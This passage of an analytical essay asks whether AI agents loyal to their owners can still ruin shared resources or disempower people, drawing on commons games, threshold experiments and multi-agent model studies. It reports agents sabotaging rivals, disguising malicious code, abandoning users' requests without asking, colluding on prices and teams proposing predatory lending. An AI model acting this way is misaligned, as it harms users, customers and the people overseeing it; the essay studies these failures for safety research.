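Someone still has to choose which intention the AI should serve. Großmann notes that a person's "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence they expected, or an outcome they would have endorsed. In Critch's story, the board instructed its AI chief executive to speed up. The board's broader goal was to keep the company in business. It expected somewhat worse decisions, and it would have endorsed only an outcome in which the directors survived. The AI obeyed the instruction and kept the company going, but didn't bring about an outcome the board would have endorsed.

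To test the sufficiency argument fairly, we need a standard for whether an AI serves its owner that we could apply before any disaster. For example, we could check whether the AI tells its owner about a threat to the owner's life as soon as it sees one, and whether it stops when the owner says so. An AI could pass both tests and still fail to prevent a catastrophe, so the claim that such AIs would keep humanity alive could be false, which makes it worth arguing about.

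### Share value and shareholders

In the dispute about the chief executive, the owner is the board, but companies also have shareholders. Christiano assumed that an aligned company would deliver real resources to its shareholders. One commenter objected that people widely consider a company's goal to be maximising its share value, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders.

A company can raise its share value by poisoning its shareholders or the society they live in. It can also make its customers dependent on it and then exploit them, even though some of them own its shares. Or it can destroy a competitor that its shareholders also partly own. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares in each of two rival companies. If one company's AI raises its share price by 10 per cent by driving the other out of business, the investor gains $10 on one holding and loses $100 on the other, for a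 net loss of $90.

The commenter called the confusion between share value and shareholder value "potentially lethal". An AI that maximises the share price because the board told it to may be aligned with that instruction while endangering everyone who owns the company, as well as people who own neither shares nor an AI. Christiano would presumably reply that the directors don't want to breathe poison either, so an AI that served them as people would tell them that raising the share price was endangering them. That reply works only if the AI serves the directors themselves and not just their instruction to raise the share price.

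### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the same worry from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people in order to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to labour and consumer spending amounts to about 70 per cent, so people do much of the work and decide much of what the economy produces. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

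If AIs do the work, run the offices and fight the wars, institutions will have much less reason to look after people. The closest existing example is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on revenue from a source such as oil instead of its citizens' taxes, and so has less need to listen to them.

The competitive pressure of the production web acts on governments as well as companies, so all of this can happen without anyone planning it. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If the government supports people who no longer earn wages, they become dependent on it, while it no longer depends on them. In the worst case, AIs outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop producing some things people need to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

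They use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the term to economies and states as well as to AIs. An economy can become misaligned in their sense "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". If so, aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

The argument is mostly theoretical and includes no estimate of how fast the process would go. Rentier states support the claim that governments listen less to people they need less. They are weaker evidence about extinction, since their populations have survived. But these governments still rely on human soldiers and officials, so no existing country shows what would happen if a government needed nobody.

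Davidson replied that the most convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AIs or leave a small group of humans in charge. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AIs could invest it for them. Like Shulman, he expected truthful AIs to warn the few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies. He found it hard to see concretely how Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power. He guessed that every human losing power despite aligned AI was a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A small ruling group might treat everyone else terribly, but it would still need a habitable planet.

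In the discussion that followed, Kulveit told Davidson that whether the story required misalignment depended on what "aligned" meant. He agreed that it did if "aligned" meant that AI safety was solved, but disagreed if it meant only that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad.

Kulveit expected the AIs that run institutions to serve the institutions, not the people nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is collected or spent. In the same way, AIs that served the American state might leave officials with nothing to do except approve the AIs' decisions. The alternative would be to align the AIs with a particular person, such as the president. Kulveit thought this would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship,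 and that both the state and its citizens would fight it.

Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Another commenter added that Charles I was beheaded and James II was driven out, so the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

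Another defender of the paper described a bargain that would need no misalignment. An owner might decide to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Each person who accepted such a deal would put pressure on others to do the same, because those others would need power in the short term to have any influence later. Davidson thought that the owner could hand over to an AI that represented the owner's interests. But this doesn't help if the owner doesn't care what happens after the hundred years.

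Nearly all directors, shareholders and presidents want to stay alive, so they need breathable air, but a company doesn't. An AI that serves the company itself has a reason to protect the air only while the company needs people or people can still tell it what to do. Davidson is right that the people in charge would have every reason to keep that control, but the directors in Critch's story had the same reason and still gave up control gradually, over many meetings.

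## Can agents that serve their owners perfectly still ruin a shared resource?

Readers can dispute whether the AIs in Critch's story were really serving anyone. A small game with numbers avoids that dispute, because we can stipulate that every AI does exactly what its owner wants and then work out what happens.

### Ten owners and one commons

Suppose ten owners run companies around the same lake. Each can expand production for a gain of 10, but each expansion does 30 in damage to the lake, and the owners share that loss equally, at 3 each. An owner who expands ends up 7 better off, while the other nine lose 27 between them, so the group loses 20.

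The owner gains 7 by expanding, whatever the others do. If nobody else expands, she moves from 0 to 7. If all nine others expand, she moves from −27 to −20. So everyone expands, and each of the ten finishes at 10 − 30 = −20, although they would all have stayed at 0 if nobody had expanded.

In general, if an expansion brings its owner a gain *g* and does total damage *D* to *N* owners, the owner's own share of the damage is *D*/*N*. She expands when

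*g* > *D*/*N*.

With ten owners, each gains 10 by expanding and bears only 3 of the damage she causes, so expanding benefits her. With two owners, each would bear 15 of the damage from her own expansion, so both would refrain. The incentive reverses at three owners, where each owner's share of the damage exactly equals her gain of 10. The number of owners affects only this incentive; if everyone expands, each ends at −20 however many there are.

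When owners differ in size, an owner refrains from expanding if she bears more than a third of the damage. On Shulman's figures, the American-led bloc had about 31 per cent of the world economy, or about 42 per cent together with China. If damage fell in proportion to output, the American-led bloc would lose about 9 from each of its own expansions, so it would go ahead. A bloc that included China would lose more than 12, so it would hold back even if nobody else did. This supports Shulman's view that a few governments are better placed than thousands of companies, as long as the Americans, their allies and China can act as one.

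Suppose every owner has a perfectly aligned adviser. Each adviser correctly tells its owner that expanding leaves her 7 better off, that the other nine advisers are telling their owners the same, and that all ten owners will end at −20. Even knowing this, she does better to expand, because she would end at −27 if she alone refrained. The advice doesn't change the gain, the damage or the number of people who share the damage. The adviser could help her negotiate a binding agreement or win support for a fine of more than 7 on anyone who expands, but either would change the game.

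A more capable adviser could even make things worse. Suppose AI raises the gain from an expansion from 10 to 16. Two owners who would have left the lake alone now both expand, because 16 is more than 15, and each ends at −14. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue more generally that systems better at exploiting opportunities can speed up the damage to whatever they share. They imagine three rival AI reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't dine, even though each system did its job flawlessly.

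The trouble comes from having several owners. One person who owned all ten companies would bear the full 30 and never expand. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) study systems in which one supervisor hands out subtasks to many AI agents. They argue that agents can know things the supervisor doesn't without causing harm, provided their incentives are fully aligned with the supervisor's. Alignment does remove the conflict when there is a single principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the tragedy of the commons among the failures that arise when agents act for principals with divergent interests, and adds that AI agents can produce such a failure without their principals asking for it or even knowing about it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulated AI agents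 overused a shared pool of computing power even though they received reports on the whole system every round.

### When the stake is survival

An owner who would ruin a lake for a profit of 7 might not risk her life for the same profit, so we now change the game to put survival at stake. An expansion still brings its owner 10, but it does no harm as long as five or fewer owners expand. If six or more do, the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Each owner values survival at 1,000.

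The situation is stable when exactly five owners expand. Each of the five has 1,010 and would lose 10 by stopping. Each of the others has 1,000 and would gain 10 by expanding, but she would die as a result.

All ten owners expanding is also stable. If one stopped, the other nine would still be expanding, so she would die anyway and lose the 10 she could have had in the meantime. No other number is stable. If fewer than five are expanding, another owner can safely join them. At six, any owner who is expanding could save herself by stopping. From seven to nine, the owners who are holding back will die whether or not they expand, so they gain by expanding.

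An owner who doesn't know what the others will do must estimate the chance that exactly five of them will expand, because her own choice decides whether everyone lives only in that case. If that chance is *p*, she gains 10 for certain by expanding and loses 1,000 × *p* on average. She refrains when *p* is above 1 per cent, because the expected loss is then larger than the gain.

If she thinks each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of expanding, independently of the rest, her chance of being decisive is about 25 per cent, and she refrains. If she thinks each is 90 per cent likely to expand, her chance of being decisive falls to about 0.7 per cent, and she expands because she expects the planet to be lost whatever she does. An honest adviser can therefore do much more good here than at the lake. If it can show her that most of the others are holding back, she has a reason to hold back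 too.

An agreement in this game can also enforce itself. If the owners agree on which five may expand, nobody needs to police the other five, because any of them who broke the agreement would die as a result. The economist Scott Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that "nature herself enforces an agreement".

Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which six players received €40 each. If they paid less than €120 in total into a common fund, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing all their remaining money. The players could not communicate, and only half of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett calculated what would happen if the players could sign a treaty under which each paid €20 and kept €20. If one player pulled out, the other five would do best to cut their total payment to €84. The player who left could then pay the missing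 €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €4 on average. Both options are worse than keeping €20 under the treaty, so no player would want to leave.

However, a limit on expansion is self-enforcing only when one more expansion would cause catastrophe. The ten owners would be safer from accidents if they agreed to let only three expand, but a fourth and a fifth could break that agreement without hurting themselves. Once five have expanded, a single owner who miscounts, or who doesn't mind dying, would kill everyone by expanding too.

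Even cautious owners risk extinction if they can't communicate. In one equilibrium of the game, each owner expands with a probability of about 18 per cent, so there is a 0.3 per cent chance that six or more expand, which would cause extinction. If they faced the same choice a hundred times, the chance of extinction would be about 28 per cent.

### A known threshold and an unknown one

So far, everyone has known that the sixth expansion is the fatal one. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't know where the threshold is. The participants were 400 students recruited at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten.

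Each student received €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, plus €20 that they couldn't spend. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

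In some groups the threshold was 150 chips, and everyone knew it. In others it could be any number from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel of fortune picked it after the students had contributed. The loss was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20.

When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, a single student had contributed far less than pledged. Knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference.

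When the threshold was unknown, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four, and it occurred in all four when the wheel was spun. Average contributions fell from more than 150 chips with a known threshold to fewer than 80, although the students proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average. About four in five gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent kept their pledges or gave more when they knew the threshold.

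These groups failed even though buying every chip they could would have guaranteed success and left each of the ten students with €30, compared with an average of €16 if nobody had bought any. Their problem was like the one at the lake. A student who bought an expensive chip could expect to lose money on it whatever the others did, but the group could not make itself safe without those chips.

The participants were students who stood to lose about €15, and they played for real only once. Governments that face extinction would presumably try harder, and they could meet again after a bad start, so the experiment is better evidence about what makes cooperation collapse than about how often it would.

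### Would better forecasts help?

If cooperation fails because the threshold is unknown, AIs that could locate the threshold might restore cooperation. How precise they would have to be depends on the stakes. Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide. One more chip then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the student who buys it. An expensive chip costs that student €0.95, after the €0.05 it pays back, so buying it is worthwhile only if *R* is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. As in the 1 per cent rule, a contribution is worthwhile only if what the contributor stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the contribution decides the outcome, exceeds its cost.

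Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups were certain to avoid catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed.

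A real forecast would probably arrive late, after years of mistrust. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment that reproduced this situation with 240 people in groups of six. Each person began with $40 and contributed in each of ten rounds. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay in a narrower range than they had thought. The researchers also calculated, under simplifying assumptions, how much players would contribute if each cared only about their own expected winnings.

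| What the group knew about the threshold | Self-interested total (chance of avoiding catastrophe) | Actual average total (chance of avoiding catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $120 (100%) | $119 (90%) |
| $0–240 throughout | $11 (5%) | $101 (42%) |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $99 (21%) | $109 (38%) |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $125 (70%) | $124 (61%) |

The less precise warning did not improve the groups' chances. The more precise one seems to have helped, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42 to 61 per cent was not statistically significant. Even with the more precise warning, only a fifth of the groups gave the $132 needed to be completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of a $120 total.

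The table gives a reason to doubt that intent alignment is enough. When the players knew least, they gave about nine times as much as self-interest would justify, which raised their chance of success from 5 to 42 per cent. An AI that maximised its owner's expected winnings would have advised each of them to give far less. If the players wanted to be generous, an aligned AI would respect that. But if they had misjudged their own interests, good advice would correct the mistake and so lower their chance of success.

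AIs might help in ways other than forecasting. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews models and behavioural experiments on games like this one, in which players benefited from delegating to autonomous but constrained agents. In one simulation, players did best in the long run by choosing an agent whose behaviour was fixed in advance, possibly because such an agent can't change course partway through.

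Extinction also moves the dividing line a long way. If the fatal number of expansions for the ten owners could be anything from one to ten, each expansion adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death. Its owner faces an expected loss of 100 for a gain of 10, so nobody expands, even without a forecast of the threshold. With 1,000 companies and a fatal number anywhere from one to 1,000, each expansion adds only 0.1 percentage points, an expected loss of 1 to its owner. Every company expands and everyone dies. With these payoffs, the changeover comes at 100 owners. Ignorance about the threshold is therefore much more dangerous in Critch's crowded economy than among a handful of governments.

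Nobody has tested whether AIs could make the forecasts precise enough for a crowded economy, and there are reasons for doubt. Barrett and Dannenberg considered uncertainty about climate thresholds largely irreducible and warned that early warning signals may fail or come too late. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, by which time it may be too late to stop. A forecast of the damage from an automated economy would also have to predict how thousands of other AIs would behave, including how they would respond to the forecast. Trivedi and colleagues argue that current training methods prepare AIs badly for this, because those methods treat the world as something that doesn't react.

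### Control without cooperation

In the lake example, ten loyal advisers still produce a bad result. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a general model of such cases. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play against each other. Things can go wrong because an agent fails to act as its principal would like (a control problem) or because the agents fail to work well together (a cooperation problem).

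In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road, and each car's preferences match its passengers' exactly. A car alone on the motorway gets a value of 6, and a car alone on the beachfront gets 2. If both take the motorway, congestion cuts the value to 3 each, and if both take the beachfront, they get nothing. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers get 3 each. If the cars had taken different roads, the passengers would have averaged 4. The passengers had perfect control over their cars, so the loss came entirely from a lack of cooperation.

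Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into a part about preferences and a part about competence, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- Individual capability is how much of what an agent could have achieved, given what the others did, it actually achieved.
- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the whole group.
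- Collective capability is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best result they could reach together.

These four measures are provably independent, meaning any three can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value. Intent alignment is closest to the first, and raising that measure to 1 for every AI therefore implies nothing about whether the AIs will cooperate.

The loss can be almost total. Suppose two owners get 100 each if both hold back and 1 each if both expand, while an owner who expands alone gets 101 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by expanding whatever the other does, so both expand, and each loses 99 out of a possible range of 101. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range, even with perfect control and only one equilibrium. They also show that, in games with many possible actions,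 this can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical, so owners who agree about nearly everything, including their wish to survive, can still do very badly.

Their main theorem sets an upper limit on how much principals lose compared with the best they could have achieved together. The limit grows with misalignment between agents and principals, with mistakes by individual agents and with failures of cooperation. When control is perfect and the agents' payoffs equal their owners', it reduces to

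loss ≤ (1 − collective capability) × (best result − worst equilibrium).

In the lake example, each owner gets 0 in the best outcome and −20 in the only equilibrium. With no collective capability, each owner can lose the full 20. If collective capability were 0.9, each could lose at most 2.

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that success on all four measures is, in general, both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. But they define collective capability by the result the agents achieve, however they achieve it, so more of it leads to better results partly by definition. The theorem doesn't show whether highly capable AIs would have this collective capability, as Kosoy and Christiano's other allies were counting on. The model also leaves out owners who step in when they see things going wrong. It refutes the idea that loyal agents automatically produce good results together, but leaves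 open whether they would learn to cooperate.

### People who own no AI

Sourbut and colleagues measure success by the welfare of the principals, which leaves out anyone without an agent. Suppose we add 90 people to the lake who own no company and no AI, and all 100 people share the damage equally. Each expansion now does only 0.3 in damage to its owner and 3 to the ten owners combined, while its owner gains 10. The owners will therefore all expand, even if they cooperate perfectly. Each owner ends at +7 and each of the others at −3, for a net loss of 200. Better bargaining among the owners would not help, because this outcome is already the best one for them as a group.

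If the air becomes unbreathable, owners die along with everyone else, so even AIs that serve only their owners have reason to prevent extinction. The danger to other people is greatest when owners can protect themselves, for example in sealed habitats. That would take far better shelters than exist today, but if AIs made them cheaper than protecting the atmosphere, the Earth could become uninhabitable while every AI served its owner perfectly. An elected government that owns AIs has reason to care about all its citizens, whether or not they own AIs, but less reason to care about people abroad. Trivedi and colleagues add that people with no control over decisions that affect them may resist or withdraw, which can break up the owners' cooperation.

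Future generations can't own an AI or resist what today's owners do. Barrett intended the loss in his model to include consequences far into the future, so his self-enforcing treaty assumes that today's decision-makers care about those consequences. Suppose that the sixth expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable 100 years later, and that each owner values survival then at 1,000 but discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. The loss is worth only about 7.6 to her today, less than the 10 she gains by expanding. She will expand even if she is certain that her expansion will end human life, and an AI that is trying to do what she wants will help her.

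## What happens when groups of AI agents share resources or goals?

Unlike the advisers to the ten owners at the lake, real AI agents are not perfectly loyal and do make mistakes, but researchers can study how groups of them behave in similar situations. These experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as agents that make decisions over many steps and respond to the results.

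### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later experiments have adapted. Five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then the catches become public and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the population collapses permanently. Starting from a full lake, the agents can catch 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each, indefinitely. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with a pasture and the other with a river that factories pollute.

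*Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses the game without the discussions, describes each agent's goal as maximising its own harvest over the long run. An agent with this goal has good reason to look after the lake. If all five hold back, each lands 120 tons in a year, but if they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each. Even if only one agent cheated that month and took all the fish the other four left behind, it would get only 60 tons.

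Most models still failed to sustain the resource. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, five times each in every version of the game. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40 per cent. Eight models never got through the year and lasted less than two months on average.

This looks more like incompetence than greed. A model's rate of choosing a sustainable catch when tested alone closely predicted how long its community survived. Reminding the agents how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink made runs last four months longer on average. Letting the agents talk also helped, as overuse rose by 22 per cent among four of the better models when they couldn't.

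The agents in the standard game have no owners, and as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, they all have the same role and the same right to harvest. A further test by Piatti and colleagues came closer to a conflict between owners. They let four GPT-4o agents settle in for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the newcomer took a lot at first, but the other four persuaded it to take less.

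### Laws that the agents write themselves

GovSim's agents could promise restraint but had no way to enforce those promises. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives agents a way to do so. Five agents again share a fishery, for 12 rounds, but each now needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that falls short and has no savings left is permanently out of the game. After each harvest, the agents can write laws as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. A law can limit catches, redistribute savings or exile a member.

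Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in 40 runs of each condition. When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs where groups had laws, compared with 52.5 per cent where they had none. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. At least one agent starved in every run without laws and in 39 of the 40 runs with laws. The agents repeatedly proposed the solution, which was to exile someone, but only 3.4 per cent of these proposals passed. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on different versions of one exile law. When the ballot named the agent to be exiled, 8 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 per cent when the exile lay in the future and the ballot named nobody.

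Two changes each raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent. One was having the models reason at length before proposing laws and voting, though every success then involved removing an agent. The other was a starting reserve of 100 units, and all five agents survived in ten of its 11 successes. The power to make binding rules therefore did little for groups that had to choose an agent to remove, and more for groups that had a reserve to share.

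### An energy reserve run dry

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) remove both the laws and the discussions. Four copies of a model each manage a small electricity producer that has a surplus by day and a larger shortfall at night. They share an energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. They also warn that drawing the reserve down heavily can reduce its future capacity for everyone, but don't ask the agents to protect it or cooperate.

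Together the four agents need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve each round, unless they cut back. The researchers kept this figure fixed in their main comparison and varied how fast the reserve refilled. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs per condition and 24 rounds per run. When the reserve could refill by at least 11 kWh a round at its fastest, all three models kept it at or very near a healthy level. When demand was 20 per cent above the maximum refill rate, they practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. The agents then had to draw on the public grid, and at least 93 per cent of that grid energy was used in the second half of the run.

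The agents could have avoided this by switching off some less urgent demand or by putting more of their daytime surplus into the reserve. To find out whether selfishness alone explained the result, the researchers estimated what four purely self-interested users would do. If the users valued each round 5 per cent less than the one before, so that electricity ten rounds away was worth 60 per cent as much as electricity now, they would have preserved the reserve. At 10 per cent, which lowers that figure to 35 per cent, they would have depleted it about as badly as the AI agents did.

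At the lake, expanding was the best choice for each of the ten owners. Here a moderately patient owner would have wanted the reserve kept, so the agents failed their owners as well as each other. The experiment can't distinguish between bad planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate. Greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the healthiest reserve level from 46 to 10 per cent, but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

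### Do better reasoners contribute less?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven agents contributed to the same pot, each token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. The agents could not talk, but each round they could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another.

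Four conventional models contributed between 14 and 19 tokens per round on average. Models trained to reason at length before answering gave fewer, from about 5 for o1-mini to nearly 13 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. More than two thirds of o1-mini's contributions were five tokens or fewer.

o3-mini contributed about 9 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11 at medium and nearly 13 at high, so more reasoning doesn't always make a model more selfish. All of these models are now old. The prompts also gave the agents no goal, so an agent that kept its tokens wasn't disobeying anyone.

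Still, the contrast with GovSim makes sense. In GovSim, an agent that wants a large catch over a year does better if it understands why some fish must be left in the lake. In a single round of the public-goods game, an agent that wants only tokens for itself does better by giving nothing, and a good reasoner is more likely to notice this. Whether more capable agents protect shared resources therefore depends partly on whether doing so also benefits them individually.

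### Three agents, three sets of orders

Agents that serve different owners will sometimes have conflicting instructions. The AI company Anthropic created such a conflict among copies of its model, Claude, and described the results in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others.

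Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each version of Claude it tested. Every version quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although some truces came only after one agent had locked out the rest.

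The truces often looked sensible. The agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But in several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute themselves by testing which language ran fastest, and the losers, without asking their users, gave up what those users had requested. One agent tried to pick measures that looked neutral but would probably favour its own language.

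Other tests went wrong because copies of a model tend to act alike. Agents sharing a job queue flooded it with programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, the agents all began betraying each other at the same moment and lost most of what they could have earned. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different developers and experiences.

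AI agents cooperated readily when it raised their profits. In a simulated market, three to eight agents sold goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's published prices to the penny. This coordination benefited the sellers at their customers' expense.

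Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". Some of its results don't clearly support the part about intelligence. Newer models were much better at reaching a truce. In another test, groups of four agents had to combine facts known only to individual members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models, whereas a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Newer models also differ in their training, however, so intelligence may not explain the difference.

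### Teams in which nobody sees the whole task

Even agents that all work for the same client can behave worse together than alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In each of its 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks were for a consultancy whose agents emailed each other, and each was based on a real case of a US federal agency acting against a company. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

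In one consultancy task, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending, and instead suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

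The ethics score for these tasks measures how well a proposal fits Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. An AI graded the proposals and could have favoured cautious wording. But human raters who assessed 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also gave teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more tasks, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap.

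Shen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the division of work. A single agent saw the whole task and thought about the ethics. In a team, an agent that searched the web or projected revenues saw only its own part, and no agent kept track of the ethical goal. Some agents raised concerns, but teammates ignored their emails and then stopped including them. In the software team, agents who were supposed to review each other's work mostly ran the existing tests and approved it.

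It is debatable whether the team at the consultancy served its client. The bank had asked for profit and got a more profitable plan. But Countrywide Financial, the lender in the real case, paid more than $300 million, so a bank that understood the risk might have preferred the single agent's advice.

The finding is also relevant to whether AIs would warn their owners of a catastrophe. In a company run by thousands of specialised agents, one agent might notice that the air was becoming unbreathable, but the others might leave this out of their emails.

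Better models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to about 0.01 on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, so teams don't always behave worse than their members.

### Were the agents aligned to begin with?

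Großmann cites this study and three others from 2026 as evidence that aligned agents can form misaligned groups. In the first of the three, pressure to conform could push a population of agents towards the opposite of the position each held by default. In the second, agents with a shared goal could end up working against each other after talking in private. In the third, changing the order in which agents interacted could change the group's decision.

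But Großmann also cautions that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. As with the production web, the agents' failures count against the sufficiency argument only if the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

The same caution applies to the other experiments. An agent trying to do what its user wanted would not normally write malware against its user's colleagues. Rehm found that a single sentence in the prompt could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent, which suggests that they had no settled goal, either their own or anyone else's. The experiments also differ in what the agents were working for and how they could coordinate.

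| Study | What each agent worked for | Could they communicate? | Could they make binding deals? | Did greater capability help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Its own long-run harvest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rehm | Its own living from a shared lake | Yes | Yes, by majority vote | Longer reasoning helped |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Its own electricity service | No | No | More reasoning helped one model of three |
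| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No stated goal | No | No | Reasoning models mostly gave less |
| Anthropic, rewriting a program | Conflicting instructions | Yes | No formal means | Newer models reached more truces |
| Shen and colleagues | One shared client | Yes | Not needed | A newer model did better in two settings of three |

The loan task is the clearest evidence that current models can behave well alone but badly in a group. The same model that refused to propose predatory lending when it worked alone proposed it when it worked in a team. A developer who tests agents one at a time could miss how they will behave together. But this doesn't show that intent alignment is insufficient, because Shen and colleagues measured whether agents obeyed a set of principles, not whether they were loyal to an owner.

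Far more capable AIs might avoid many of these failures, since they would presumably understand how a fish stock recovers and realise that a rival programmer has its own orders. But better reasoning would not remove the incentive to expand at the lake. The experiments also provide little evidence about how owners would respond, because no agent had a real owner who could lose a fortune, overrule it or die.

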